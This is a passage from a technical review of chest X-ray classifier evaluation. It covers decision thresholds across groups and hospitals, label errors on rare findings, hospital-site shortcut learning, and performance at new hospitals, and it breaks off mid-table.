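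The tail-aware rule depends less on the groups than its description suggests. All groups share one threshold for each finding, and lowering it never reduces sensitivity in any group. Maximising the worst group's sensitivity is therefore nearly the same as lowering the threshold until precision is about to drop below 5%. Sensitivity in the worst groups rose because the classifier flagged more patients in every group.

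Rare findings occur about 3.7 times per 100 images in both test sets. On VinDr-CXR the classifier raised 4.9 alerts for them per 100 images at the F1 thresholds and 38.9 at the tail-aware ones. If the miss rates apply to all the rare findings pooled, those 34 extra alerts identified less than one extra case. Requiring a precision of 10% instead of 5% cut the alerts to 18.2 and raised the miss rate only from 26.9% to 31.3%. On MIMIC-CXR the tail-aware thresholds raised alerts from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 images. With the 10% requirement, alerts rose only to 7.1, and the miss rate still fell from 86.6% to 81.1%. The 10% requirement looks like the better tradeoff on both test sets, though Pham and colleagues leave the choice to each hospital because it depends on how many alerts the radiologists can review.

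### One threshold, different error rates

A shared threshold can also treat groups differently when the classifier ranks patients equally well in each. Return to the invented example and add a second group whose scores are all lower by 0.5, for ill and healthy patients alike. The two distributions are still 1.5 apart, so AUROC is still 0.86. But the score that separates flagged from unflagged patients, 0.66, now sits higher relative to everyone in the second group:

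| Group | AUROC | Sensitivity | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.86 | 80% | 26% |
| Second | 0.86 | 63% | 12% |

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 117 chest X-ray classifiers, built from nine existing networks and 13 findings. They gave each classifier one threshold, set to find 80% of positive validation cases. AUROC did not differ significantly between racial groups for any classifier in Boston or at Stanford, but the share of healthy patients flagged did for 107 classifiers in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The gap in that share between the highest and lowest group was typically 12 patients per 100 in Boston and 6 at Stanford.

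Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings. Among Boston patients under 40, the median classifier flagged 13% of Hispanic or Latino patients without the finding, compared with 28% of White patients without it. Among patients with the finding, it caught 50% of those who were Hispanic or Latino and 70% of those who were White. Comparing only false alarms would have made the classifiers appear to work better for the Hispanic or Latino patients.

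The absence of significant AUROC differences between racial groups does not rule out moderate differences in ranking. In Boston, the typical difference between the best and worst racial group was 0.060, but a difference usually had to be about 0.082 to reach significance. Ranking did differ between age groups within hospitals for 64 of the 117 classifiers, and changing the decision thresholds cannot correct those differences.

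### Separate thresholds for groups and hospitals

The obvious remedy is to give each group its own threshold. In the invented example, lowering the second group's threshold by 0.5 gives both groups a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 26%, without retraining. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining thresholds before retraining a classifier, partly because retraining achieved little. Their networks trained on racially balanced data had about the same gap in false positives as a network with random weights. They did not test separate thresholds.

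The main objection to using different thresholds for different groups is that the cost formula above, t = 1 / (1 + c), does not depend on the patient's group. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves more generally that if scores are calibrated within every group and the costs of errors are the same across groups, the same threshold minimises harm for every group. Using two thresholds would then mean flagging one patient but not another with the same risk.

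Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can have different error rates at two hospitals that use the same threshold. In the invented example, the 1.7% threshold flags 80% of the ill and 26% of the healthy. At a second hospital, where the images are just as informative but 10% of patients are ill, the same threshold flags 98% of the ill and 68% of the healthy, because the same image implies a higher probability of disease there. Equalising the rates would mean leaving some patients at the second hospital unflagged although their risk is above 1.7%, or flagging some at the first whose risk is below it. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) objects to equalising false positive rates for this reason, but accepts different thresholds where an error harms one group more than another.

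This objection depends on calibration within each group, which classifiers often lack. For example, Lotfinia and colleagues weighted the two labels equally in training, so their scores were not meant as true probabilities. Good calibration over all patients is not enough. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) constructs a population of 50 men and 50 women in which the predicted risks are right on average, yet decisions at a threshold of 0.5 harm a subgroup. If a score of 0.3 means a 30% risk in one group and a 15% risk in another, the groups need different score cut-offs for patients with equal risk to be treated the same way.

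A developer can get the same result by recalibrating the scores for each group and then applying one threshold to the corrected probabilities. Calling this method blind to the group would be misleading, because the recalibration uses each patient's group.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* uses diabetes screening to show the effect of leaving race and ethnicity out of risk scores. Without them, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a screening they would be expected to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients get one expected to do them more harm than good.

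Setting thresholds for small groups is difficult. With ten positive cases, a sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of about 13 points, so one or two patients can decide the threshold. To check whether a group gains from a new threshold, a hospital can compute the group's net benefit, which counts the cases found and subtracts t / (1 − t) of a case for each false alarm, where t is the threshold. If 1.7% is the right threshold in the invented example, using it gives a net benefit of about 115 found cases per 10,000 patients, compared with 26 for flagging everyone and 6 for the 50% threshold. Net benefit is less suitable for comparing groups because, as *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) points out, a policy of treating nobody scores zero in every group, however many of its members are ill.

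The case for separate thresholds is stronger for hospitals than for demographic groups. Setting a threshold for each hospital requires no sensitive data about group membership, and each hospital can collect cases from all its patients. The possible gain is also large. Rafferty and Rajan chose thresholds at one hospital and applied them unchanged at others. One of their networks, trained on the NIH images, had an average AUROC of 0.913 on NIH patients and 0.895 on patients from the Spanish hospital, so it ranked patients almost as well there, but its specificity fell from 84% to 9%. New thresholds would probably recover most of that loss. They would not help the same type of network trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on CheXpert, because its AUROC fell from 0.872 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing.

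### Label errors and rare findings

Every threshold above depends on labels that tell the developer which patients are ill, and wrong labels do the most damage when the finding is rare. Suppose the labelling software catches 90% of true cases and wrongly labels 1% of the other patients as positive. Among 10,000 patients:

| Patients who have the finding | Correct positive labels | Wrong positive labels | Share of positive labels that are correct |
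|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The software performs equally well in both rows. But for the rare finding, a perfect classifier would appear to miss 52% of cases, because it would correctly classify the 99 mislabelled patients as healthy.

Rafferty and Rajan's audit suggests that errors on this scale occur. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. The table shows how often each radiologist agreed with the label.

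| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

Agreement was lowest for the last three labels, which are less common in both collections than an enlarged heart or an effusion. With 20 images per label, each figure could easily be off by 20 points. Rarity also only partly explains the low agreement. Pneumonia and pneumothorax can be subtle, and the two radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. Rafferty and Rajan also renamed the "Lung Lesion" label "lung cancer", so a radiologist who saw a harmless lesion would have had reason to reject it. Still, for 64 of the 70 CheXpert images with a disputed label, the written report supported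 the radiologist's reading, which points to errors in the labelling software.

A report and an image can support different labels, so better software would not solve the problem. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had radiologists at Cambridge University Hospitals label 650 images and, separately, the 650 matching reports. Of the 618 findings marked positive from the reports, 40% were negative on the image. Of the 794 marked positive from the images, 59% were negative in the reports. Neither source is simply right, because the doctor who wrote the report knew the patient's history and the radiologists who labelled the images did not. Eight of the 12 abnormalities had fewer than 50 positive cases from either source, too few for the team's main comparison of classifiers.

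Label errors may explain part of the contrast between the two collections in Pham and colleagues' study. Radiologists labelled the VinDr-CXR images directly, whereas the MIMIC-CXR labels come from reports. Some of the 74% of rare findings that the classifier still missed on MIMIC-CXR may therefore never have been visible on the image, though the study cannot show how many. The contrast may also arise partly because MIMIC-CXR has more rare findings to tell apart.

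Wrong labels distort the choice of threshold as well as the score. In the 1% row above, only 48% of the labelled cases are true cases, and the rest are mislabelled healthy patients. To find 80% of the labelled cases, even a classifier that flags every true case must also flag 62% of the mislabelled patients. If those patients look like other healthy patients, the classifier will flag 62% of all healthy people at that threshold.

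Having radiologists check a modest number of images would prevent this. With 100 confirmed cases, a sensitivity of 80% has a confidence interval of about ±8 points. At the error rates in the example, radiologists would have to review about 210 images with a positive label to confirm 100 cases, compared with 10,000 drawn at random. The smaller sample leaves out the cases that the software missed, and if those are the subtle ones, the classifier's true sensitivity will be lower than the estimate.

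## Hospital site as a shortcut on chest X-rays

Better thresholds and cleaner labels help only if a classifier has learned to recognise the disease. A classifier trained on images from several hospitals can also score well by recognising which hospital took each image, because disease rates usually differ between hospitals. Such a classifier tends to miss the disease at hospitals where it is rare and raise false alarms at hospitals where it is common.

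### How an X-ray reveals its hospital

Hospitals use different X-ray machines and image-processing software, and they position patients differently. Removing everything except the lungs from an image does not remove these differences, because a scanner affects the whole image. Compton and colleagues tested how little of an image is enough for a network to identify the hospital. They cut squares of different sizes from the centre of images from the four public collections, enlarged each square to the network's usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, and trained a network to identify the source.

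| Size of the central square | Boston or Stanford against NIH or Alicante | All four hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 (whole image) | 100% | 99.9% |
| 64 × 64 | 100% | 97.4% |
| 32 × 32 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% | 73.0% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the first test and 25% in the second. The smallest square covers about 0.1% of the image and lies far from the edges, where technicians place markers.

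Some of this signal may come from how the public files were prepared. The Boston and Stanford images are available as JPEGs and the other two collections as PNGs, and JPEG compression alters small blocks of pixels. That could explain why the JPEG pair remains so easy to tell from the PNG pair at 8 by 8 pixels, while separating all four hospitals gets harder. A classifier that takes images straight from the scanners could not use this difference in compression, but it could still use differences between the machines.

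Networks trained only to detect disease also encode which hospital an X-ray came from. Compton and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the hospital from the values in each disease network's second-to-last layer. They did this separately for ill and healthy patients, so that differences in disease rates could not help the classifier. Accuracy was nearly perfect for every combination of hospitals, including hospitals that had supplied no training images. The same values predicted the disease with only 70–80% accuracy.

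This does not prove the networks used the hospital to predict disease. Compton and colleagues cite a 2019 study of hip X-rays by Badgeley and colleagues, in which even a network with random weights tended to group images by scanner type. The information is therefore present before training, and whether a network relies on it depends partly on how well it predicts the label.

It can be very useful, because disease rates differ widely between the four collections:

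| Label | Boston | Stanford | NIH | Alicante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 11.8% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Fluid around the lungs (effusion) | 23.2% | 40.3% | 11.9% | 6.0% |
| Partly collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 20.1% | 15.5% | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 4.2% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
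| Consolidation | 4.7% | 6.8% | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| Any of these seven | 50.7% | 70.4% | 28.0% | 23.0% |
| No Finding | 34.8% | 9.0% | 53.7% | 36.1% |

Pneumothorax labels are about 30 times as common in the Stanford collection as in the Alicante collection. A network trained on both can lower its training loss for pneumothorax by predicting a higher probability for every Stanford image.

Data from a single hospital can have the same problem on a smaller scale. One department may have its own scanner and see sicker patients than the others, so the marks that scanner leaves on its images predict disease. Such factors are harder to check than the name of the hospital because the public datasets do not record them.

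### Early evidence from pneumonia and COVID-19

The best-known early study is by Zech and colleagues (2018), who trained pneumonia classifiers on images from different hospitals. Compton and colleagues credit them with being the first to show that a network can identify the source hospital with high accuracy. Zech and colleagues also found that, when the test set contained patients from two hospitals, training on both gave higher average accuracy and AUROC than training on either alone. This does not show that the pooled classifier was better at detecting pneumonia, because a network that had learned to recognise the hospital would also score higher on both measures.

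The COVID-19 pandemic made the problem worse because early datasets often took images of infected and uninfected patients from different sources. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers trained on such data relied on shortcuts. Yang and colleagues cite that work as an example of networks using erroneous markings on an image instead of the disease.

### What a pure hospital detector would score

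Suppose that 90% of the pneumonia patients in a dataset come from Hospital A and 90% of the patients without pneumonia ("healthy", for short) come from Hospital B. A classifier that uses no signs of disease but identifies the hospital perfectly could label everyone from Hospital A as having pneumonia and everyone from Hospital B as healthy.

| Group | Share of patients with that label | Classifier's answer | Accuracy |
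|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, pneumonia | 90% | pneumonia | 100% |
| Hospital A, healthy | 10% | pneumonia | 0% |
| Hospital B, healthy | 90% | healthy | 100% |
| Hospital B, pneumonia | 10% | healthy | 0% |

Sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, so average accuracy, balanced accuracy and worst-class accuracy are all 90%, however common pneumonia is. Group-balanced accuracy is 50% and worst-group accuracy is 0%.

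AUROC is the probability that a random pneumonia patient scores above a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. The pneumonia patient comes from Hospital A and the healthy one from Hospital B in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, and the classifier ranks all of these correctly. Both patients come from the same hospital in another 18% of pairs, which are ties. Therefore

AUROC = 0.81 + 0.18 / 2 = 0.90

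Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random guessing. A developer who calculated AUROC separately for each hospital would discover the failure immediately.

Differences milder than a 90/10 split also inflate a pooled AUROC. For any two hospitals, the AUROC of a pure hospital detector is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. If a developer pools the Stanford and NIH images to predict edema, 95% of the patients with edema come from Stanford and 44% of those without it come from the NIH, so the detector's AUROC is about 0.70. For pneumonia in Boston and at the NIH, it is about 0.62. In both cases, the pooled AUROC would also overstate the performance of a classifier with some real skill.

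### The CXRMultisite experiments

Researchers have deliberately built datasets with a split this extreme to see what a network learns from them. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues drew 90% of their pneumonia images from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of their healthy images from CheXpert. They balanced the two labels, which left 12,446 images for training and validation, and shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They reversed the link in a separate test set of 400 images, where 90% of the pneumonia images came from CheXpert.

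Ordinary training scored 89% on held-out images with the original link and 37% on the reversed test set, where guessing would score 50%. A pure hospital detector would score 90% and 10%, so this network had learned something about pneumonia as well. The two scores show roughly how much. Let m be its accuracy when the hospital points to the correct label and n its accuracy when the hospital points to the wrong one. If both stay the same in the two tests, then

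0.9m + 0.1n = 89 and 0.1m + 0.9n = 37

which gives m of about 96% and n of about 31%. When the hospital and the lungs pointed to different answers, the network followed the hospital more than two-thirds of the time.

*Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) describes a similar dataset built from images from the NIH and the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center in China. In the two training sets, 90% and 80% of the pneumonia patients come from the NIH, compared with 10% in the test set. The average pneumonia images from the two hospitals differ visibly along the top edge. The patients probably differ too, since the Guangzhou hospital specialises in women and children, so a network could identify the hospital from body size and shape as well as from scanner marks.

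The CXRMultisite task in the 2023 benchmark keeps the 90/10 split but has far more images and leaves pneumonia rare. Yang and colleagues give the total number of training images and the sizes of the largest and smallest groups, and the other two groups follow from the split:

| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Hospital A, pneumonia | about 5,170 |
| Hospital A, healthy | about 33,300 |
| Hospital B, healthy | 299,089 |
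| Hospital B, pneumonia | 574 |

The next table compares a pure hospital detector on this dataset with two classifiers from the benchmark. One had ordinary training, and the other was trained with balanced softmax, a loss that corrects for the rarity of a label so that the network's outputs are roughly the probabilities for a population in which half the patients are ill.

| Score | Pure hospital detector | Balanced softmax | Ordinary training |
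|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 89.1% | 98.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Group-balanced accuracy | 50% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Precision for pneumonia | 13% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.929 | 0.931 |

The balanced-softmax classifier behaves almost exactly like the hospital detector, flagging nearly everyone at Hospital A and nearly no one at Hospital B. With m and n defined as before, its balanced accuracy is 0.9m + 0.1n = 90.0 and its group-balanced accuracy is (m + n) / 2 = 50.4, so m is 99.9% and n is 0.9%.

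Ordinary training produced different-looking results, but the classifier probably learned much the same thing. It flagged nobody, which is correct for the 98.3% of patients without pneumonia. Based on the hospital alone, even a patient at Hospital A has only a 13% chance of pneumonia, well below a threshold of 0.5. The classifier's outputs were close to the observed frequencies, with an average calibration error of 0.3 percentage points. They could still rank Hospital A's patients above Hospital B's, which would explain how the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.931 without ever diagnosing pneumonia.

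That AUROC is slightly higher than the detector's 0.90, so the network must have picked up some evidence of disease. If every image from Hospital A scored above every image from Hospital B, the pooled AUROC would be

0.81 + 0.09 × (AUROC within A + AUROC within B)

Setting this equal to 0.931 gives an average AUROC within the hospitals of about 0.67. Perfect classification within each hospital would raise the pooled AUROC only to 0.99, so pooled scores between 0.90 and 0.99 cover nearly the whole range of within-hospital performance, from useless to perfect. Most readers would consider any pooled score in that range excellent.

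Worst-class accuracy can also miss this failure. It is zero for ordinary training, so the developer can see that something is wrong. The obvious response is to lower the threshold or correct for the rarity of pneumonia. Balanced softmax makes that correction and has a worst-class accuracy of about 89%, but its worst-group accuracy is 0.5%. A developer who does not divide the results by hospital would conclude that the problem was a rare label and that the new training loss had solved it.

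### Two inconsistencies in the benchmark

The benchmark paper has two unexplained inconsistencies about CXRMultisite. The first is in the worst-group accuracy for ordinary training, which is 50.1% in the main results table but 0.0% in the appendix's detailed results for the same method and setting. MIMICNotes has a similar mismatch, 80.4% against 24.2%, while the figures for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert agree. Yang and colleagues' last revision of the paper, in August 2023, still has both sets of figures.

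The other scores support a worst-group accuracy of 0.0%. A classifier that flags nobody has zero accuracy in both pneumonia groups, so its worst-group accuracy cannot be 50.1%.

The main table may contain a different measure for these two tasks, such as the AUROC within the worse hospital or the worse sex. A classifier that only detected the hospital would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each hospital, and most of the MIMICNotes figures are a little below the overall AUROC, as expected for the sex that is harder to classify. However, eight of the 17 methods have CXRMultisite figures between 50.0% and 50.2%, all with the same spread of 0.9 points, and the appendix shows that these eight gave all or nearly all patients the same answer. That looks more like the accuracy of a constant answer on a test set with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients. But equal numbers would not explain the MIMICNotes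 column, so the source of the 50.1% is unresolved.

The direction of the 90/10 split is also doubtful. According to the paper, 90% of the pneumonia patients come from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert. But 299,089 healthy training images come from one hospital, and CheXpert has only 222,792 images in the whole benchmark, while MIMIC-CXR has 357,167. Hospital B is therefore almost certainly the Boston hospital and Hospital A Stanford, the reverse of the paper's description. That description matches the smaller dataset of Puli and colleagues, so it may have been carried over from there. The paper does not give enough detail to confirm this, but swapping the hospitals' names would not change the scores.

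### Adding a second hospital to the training data

The link between hospital and disease in CXRMultisite is artificial. Compton and colleagues asked how much harm ordinary differences in disease rates between hospitals do when a developer adds a second hospital's images to the training data.

They used the four public collections and the nine labels in the table of disease rates, and trained a separate network for each label. Each comparison was between a network trained on one hospital's images and another trained on the same images plus those of a second hospital. They tested both networks on held-out patients from the two hospitals. Four hospitals form 12 ordered pairs, so nine labels gave 108 comparisons, each with three training runs. They scored each network by its worst-group accuracy over four groups, the ill and healthy patients at each hospital.

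This design favours the second network, since its additional images come from the hospital that the first network was not trained on. Yet worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. When the team reduced the combined dataset to the size of the original one, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons. Part of the benefit of adding a second hospital therefore comes from having more images.

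The 43% means that the expected benefit of training on the test hospital is unreliable, and for some diseases it was mostly absent. Performance on cardiomegaly improved in almost every comparison, but performance on pneumonia improved in few and got much worse in many. The 43% does not mean that a second hospital usually does harm, because small random changes would produce a decline in about half the comparisons even if the second hospital made no difference.

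Median worst-group accuracy was 36% for cardiomegaly and 16% for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that networks rely more on the hospital when the disease is hard to see. They also say that the hospitals' labels may differ, which is a serious possibility for pneumonia because radiologists often reject that label.

To check whether the networks were using the hospital to predict disease, the team divided the test patients into two groups. The "shortcut" patients are those whom a classifier relying only on the hospital would get right, namely ill patients at the hospital with the higher disease rate and healthy patients at the other. The rest are "leftover" patients. A network that starts to rely on the hospital should get better on the shortcut patients and worse on the leftover ones. This happened in 37 of the 47 declines. The worst group also consisted of leftover patients in 44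 of the 47 declines, and in 92 of all 108 comparisons.

Some of the declines could have a simpler cause, a lower disease rate in the combined training data. Adding a hospital with few ill patients lowers that rate and the network's predicted probabilities, so the network misses more ill patients if the threshold stays the same. The median accuracies of 16% and 36% suggest that the thresholds were already too high for many of these labels. The team also found that for most diseases, worst-group accuracy fell more when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one, which fits this explanation. The changes predicted by a regression on the disease and the ratio of the two rates had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes.

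The 37 cases fit the shortcut better. Lower probabilities would make the network more accurate for healthy patients at both hospitals, including those at the hospital with the higher disease rate, who make up most of the leftover patients for most labels. Accuracy on the leftover patients should therefore have risen, but it fell. The simpler explanation may still apply to the other ten declines and may have added to the harm in some of the 37. Retesting the networks with a new threshold for each hospital would help separate the two causes.

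### Balancing disease rates between hospitals

If the disease is equally common at every hospital in the training data, knowing the hospital alone does not help predict it. The easiest way to equalize the rates is to discard images. Compton and colleagues removed healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate until its rate matched the other's, and repeated their comparisons.

| Comparisons | Effect of balancing |
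|---|---|
| 47 in which the second hospital had lowered worst-group accuracy | Better than the unbalanced pair in 45, and better than one hospital alone in 33 |
| 61 in which the second hospital had raised it | Worse than the unbalanced pair in 26 |

Balancing therefore reversed most of the 47 declines, but in 14 of those cases training on one hospital still gave higher worst-group accuracy. Overall, worst-group accuracy was lower with the balanced pair than with a single hospital in 27% of comparisons, or about 29. Since 14 of those were among the original declines, balancing must have turned about 15 improvements into declines.

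The main drawback of balancing disease rates across hospitals is that it discards data. Matching Boston's pneumonia rate of 6.8% would require removing about 91,000 of the NIH collection's 113,000 images. When Compton and colleagues held the total number of images constant, so that balancing no longer shrank the dataset, only 16% of comparisons showed a decline relative to a single hospital. Balancing helped most where the two hospitals' disease rates were furthest apart. Predictions from a regression on the disease and the size of that difference had a correlation of 0.74 with the effect of balancing.

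Balancing may have helped both by removing the shortcut and by raising the overall disease rate. Discarding only healthy patients raises that rate, from 5.1% to 6.8% in the Boston and NIH example, so the network predicts higher probabilities and misses fewer ill patients at the same threshold. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

Puli and colleagues showed mathematically why a network trained on balanced data can still depend on the hospital. Some image features are affected by both the disease and the hospital. Suppose pneumonia makes the lungs look one shade whiter, and so does the software at Hospital A. Lungs one shade whiter than normal could then belong to an ill patient at Hospital B or a healthy one at Hospital A. If the network can identify the hospital from the rest of the image, it can correct for the software and classify both patients correctly. If it cannot, its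 best prediction depends on the proportion of each kind of patient in the training data, and may be wrong where the proportions differ. Balancing the data changes these proportions but does not make the image less ambiguous.

Compton and colleagues found some support for this in their results. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, and the hospital could be identified from the values inside the atelectasis networks with 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for other labels. But atelectasis is only one label, and it could differ from the others for many reasons.

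Reweighting achieves the same balance without discarding images. Each training image gets a weight equal to the overall frequency of its label divided by the frequency of that label at its hospital:

weight = P(label) / P(label | hospital)

Reweighting CXRMultisite so that pneumonia makes up 1.7% of the weighted data at both hospitals would give each of the 574 pneumonia images from Hospital B a weight of about nine, and each of the 5,170 from Hospital A a weight of about one-eighth. The Hospital B images would then carry nearly nine-tenths of the total weight on pneumonia, so any wrong labels among them would have a large effect. Compton and colleagues did not test reweighting, but they cite earlier work in which it performed about as well as discarding images.

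Neither the disease nor the difference in rates reliably predicts whether adding a second hospital will help, so a developer has to train the model with and without that hospital's data and compare accuracy in all four groups. The small number of ill patients at the hospital where the disease is rare often limits this comparison. PadChest has about 310 frontal images with a pneumothorax, so a test set with a tenth of the patients contains about 31. At an accuracy of 50%, the 95% interval for that group is about ±18 points, wide enough to hide a substantial decline.

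## Performance at hospitals absent from the training data

Most hospitals that use a classifier will not have supplied any of its training images. External validation means testing the classifier on patients from such a hospital. The results can be hard to interpret because hospitals differ in several ways at once, and each difference affects the scores differently.

### What changes at a new hospital

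The invented classifier described earlier has a cut-off that flags 80% of ill patients and 26% of healthy ones. Where 2% of patients are ill, 6% of those flagged have the disease. Suppose a second hospital differs only in its disease rate, which is 10%. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same, because none of them depends on how many patients are ill, but precision rises from 6% to 25%. The predicted probabilities are now too low, because the true odds of disease are 5.4 times as high as at the first hospital. A patient with a predicted probability of 1.7% has a true probability of about 8.6%.

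A different mix of patients can make the disease harder to recognise. If the second hospital sees milder cases, whose average score is 1.0 instead of 1.5, AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.76 and sensitivity from 80% to 63%.

The effect of a new X-ray machine depends on how it changes the classifier's scores. If it lowers every score by 0.5, AUROC is unchanged but sensitivity again falls to 63%. If it adds random noise as large as the existing spread of scores, AUROC falls to 0.77. New thresholds can correct the uniform shift but not the noise.

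Labelling practice can change every measured score even if the classifier performs as before. In *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification in a Veterans Healthcare Administration Population*, Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025) scored one classifier's outputs against two sets of labels, which the CheXpert software and its successor, CheXbert, extracted from the same radiology reports. For an enlarged heart, AUROC was 0.753 with the CheXpert labels and 0.862 with the CheXbert labels. For pneumonia, it was 0.683 and 0.755.

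| What differs | Sensitivity | Precision | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease rate only | same | changes | same | changes |
| Patient mix | changes | changes | changes | holds only if the probabilities were right for each kind of patient |
| Machine that shifts all scores equally | changes | changes | same | changes |
| Machine that hides detail | changes | changes | falls | changes |
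| Labelling practice | measured value changes | measured value changes | measured value changes | measured value changes |

Differences in disease rates and image features usually occur together. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared public X-ray collections and found significant differences in both, overall and within most demographic groups. A developer therefore cannot determine from one external score which difference caused a loss in performance.

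### How much accuracy classifiers lose

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, November 2026) tested two networks trained on the NIH images on 720 images from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi, all labelled by panels of radiologists. The networks mostly still ranked patients well at the new hospitals, but the NIH thresholds no longer worked well. The convolutional network's average AUROC over the shared findings was 0.857 at the NIH and 0.824 at Stanford. At the NIH thresholds, however, its sensitivity for edema fell from 42% to 0.8% (one of Stanford's 121 cases), and its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 41% to 14%. Its AUROC at Stanford was above 0.82 for both findings, so new thresholds could recover much of the lost sensitivity.

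Thresholds can also produce more false positives at new hospitals. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that specificity fell by up to 24% in external tests, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most of them.

Average AUROC was higher in Hanoi than at the NIH, 0.893 against 0.829 on the same ten findings. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that the Hanoi labels were cleaner, since software produced the NIH labels. The choice of test cases can also raise external scores. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), every entry had higher average precision on the external NIH images than on the internal Spanish ones. The organisers had screened the NIH reports for likely cases, which radiologists then confirmed, whereas 80% of the 305 Spanish images showed the same finding, a curved spine. A higher external score is therefore weak evidence that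 a classifier works better at the new hospital.

Rafferty and Rajan measured much larger losses. They trained seven types of network on each of the four main public collections and tested each network on all four. The table gives one of their measures, AUPRC, averaged over six labels for one network type, DenseNet161. AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is close to average precision.

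| Trained on | Tested in Boston | Tested at Stanford | Tested at the NIH | Tested in Alicante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.670 | 0.163 | 0.157 | 0.172 |
| Stanford | 0.174 | 0.585 | 0.185 | 0.405 |
| NIH | 0.218 | 0.182 | 0.770 | 0.247 |
| Alicante | 0.188 | 0.206 | 0.559 | 0.822 |

Random guessing would score about 0.17 at every hospital, because the six label counts in each collection add up to roughly the number of images. Nine of the 12 external results are 0.22 or lower, so differences in disease rates cannot be the main cause.

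F1 also fell sharply with the thresholds from the training hospital. For a ResNet50 trained at Stanford and tested in Boston, it fell from 0.846 to 0.341. Specificity fell from 79% to 32%, while sensitivity rose from 84% to 90%. The true fall in F1 was probably smaller, because the sensitivity and specificity reported at Stanford imply an F1 there of about 0.6, rather than 0.846, when a sixth of patients have each label.

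The two studies got different results when networks trained on NIH images were tested on Stanford images. Chapagai and colleagues' two networks had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.82, but all seven of Rafferty and Rajan's had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.54. Bad labels cannot explain the low scores, since the same seven network types reached 0.74 to 0.85 on the Stanford labels when they were trained on Stanford images. That all seven did so poorly suggests a problem in how the team prepared the images or labels. Rafferty and Rajan's results are therefore better read as an example of how badly a transfer can go than as an estimate of the usual loss.

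Chandrashekar and colleagues found only small losses for most labels. They took a network trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 259,361 images of outpatients at the Veterans Healthcare Administration in Boston, 93% of whom were men. AUROC fell significantly for only two of the 14 labels, support devices (from 0.876 to 0.793) and a widened outline of the heart and central chest (from 0.727 to 0.519). But the comparison set from the training hospital had only 293 patients, so the study could easily have missed moderate losses. For example, AUROC for fractures fell from 0.714 to 0.619, which was not significant.

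The drop in AUROC for a widened central chest comes at least partly from labelling. The older labelling software assigned that label to 16.1% of the veterans' examinations, and the newer software to only 3.5%. With the newer labels, AUROC was 0.600, still well below the figure at the training hospital. AUROC also declined between 2020 and 2022 for almost every label. MIMIC-CXR ends in 2016, so a classifier trained on it can face different circumstances at another hospital simply because time has passed.

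### The multinational comparison

The broadest external comparison, *Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets* (Xu, Li et al., 2025), tested eight models built by other teams on 37 tasks. Three were conventional image classifiers, and five were vision-language models, which learn from X-rays together with text such as radiology reports. The test data came from six public datasets from the US, Spain, India and Vietnam, and three private datasets from four Chinese hospitals. None of the models had been trained on the private datasets.

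The table compares average scores on the 11 public tasks that every model could do with those on the four Chinese tasks (pneumonia, effusion, pneumothorax and fracture).

| Model | Public AUROC | Public AUPRC | Chinese AUROC | Chinese AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVL (vision-language) | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
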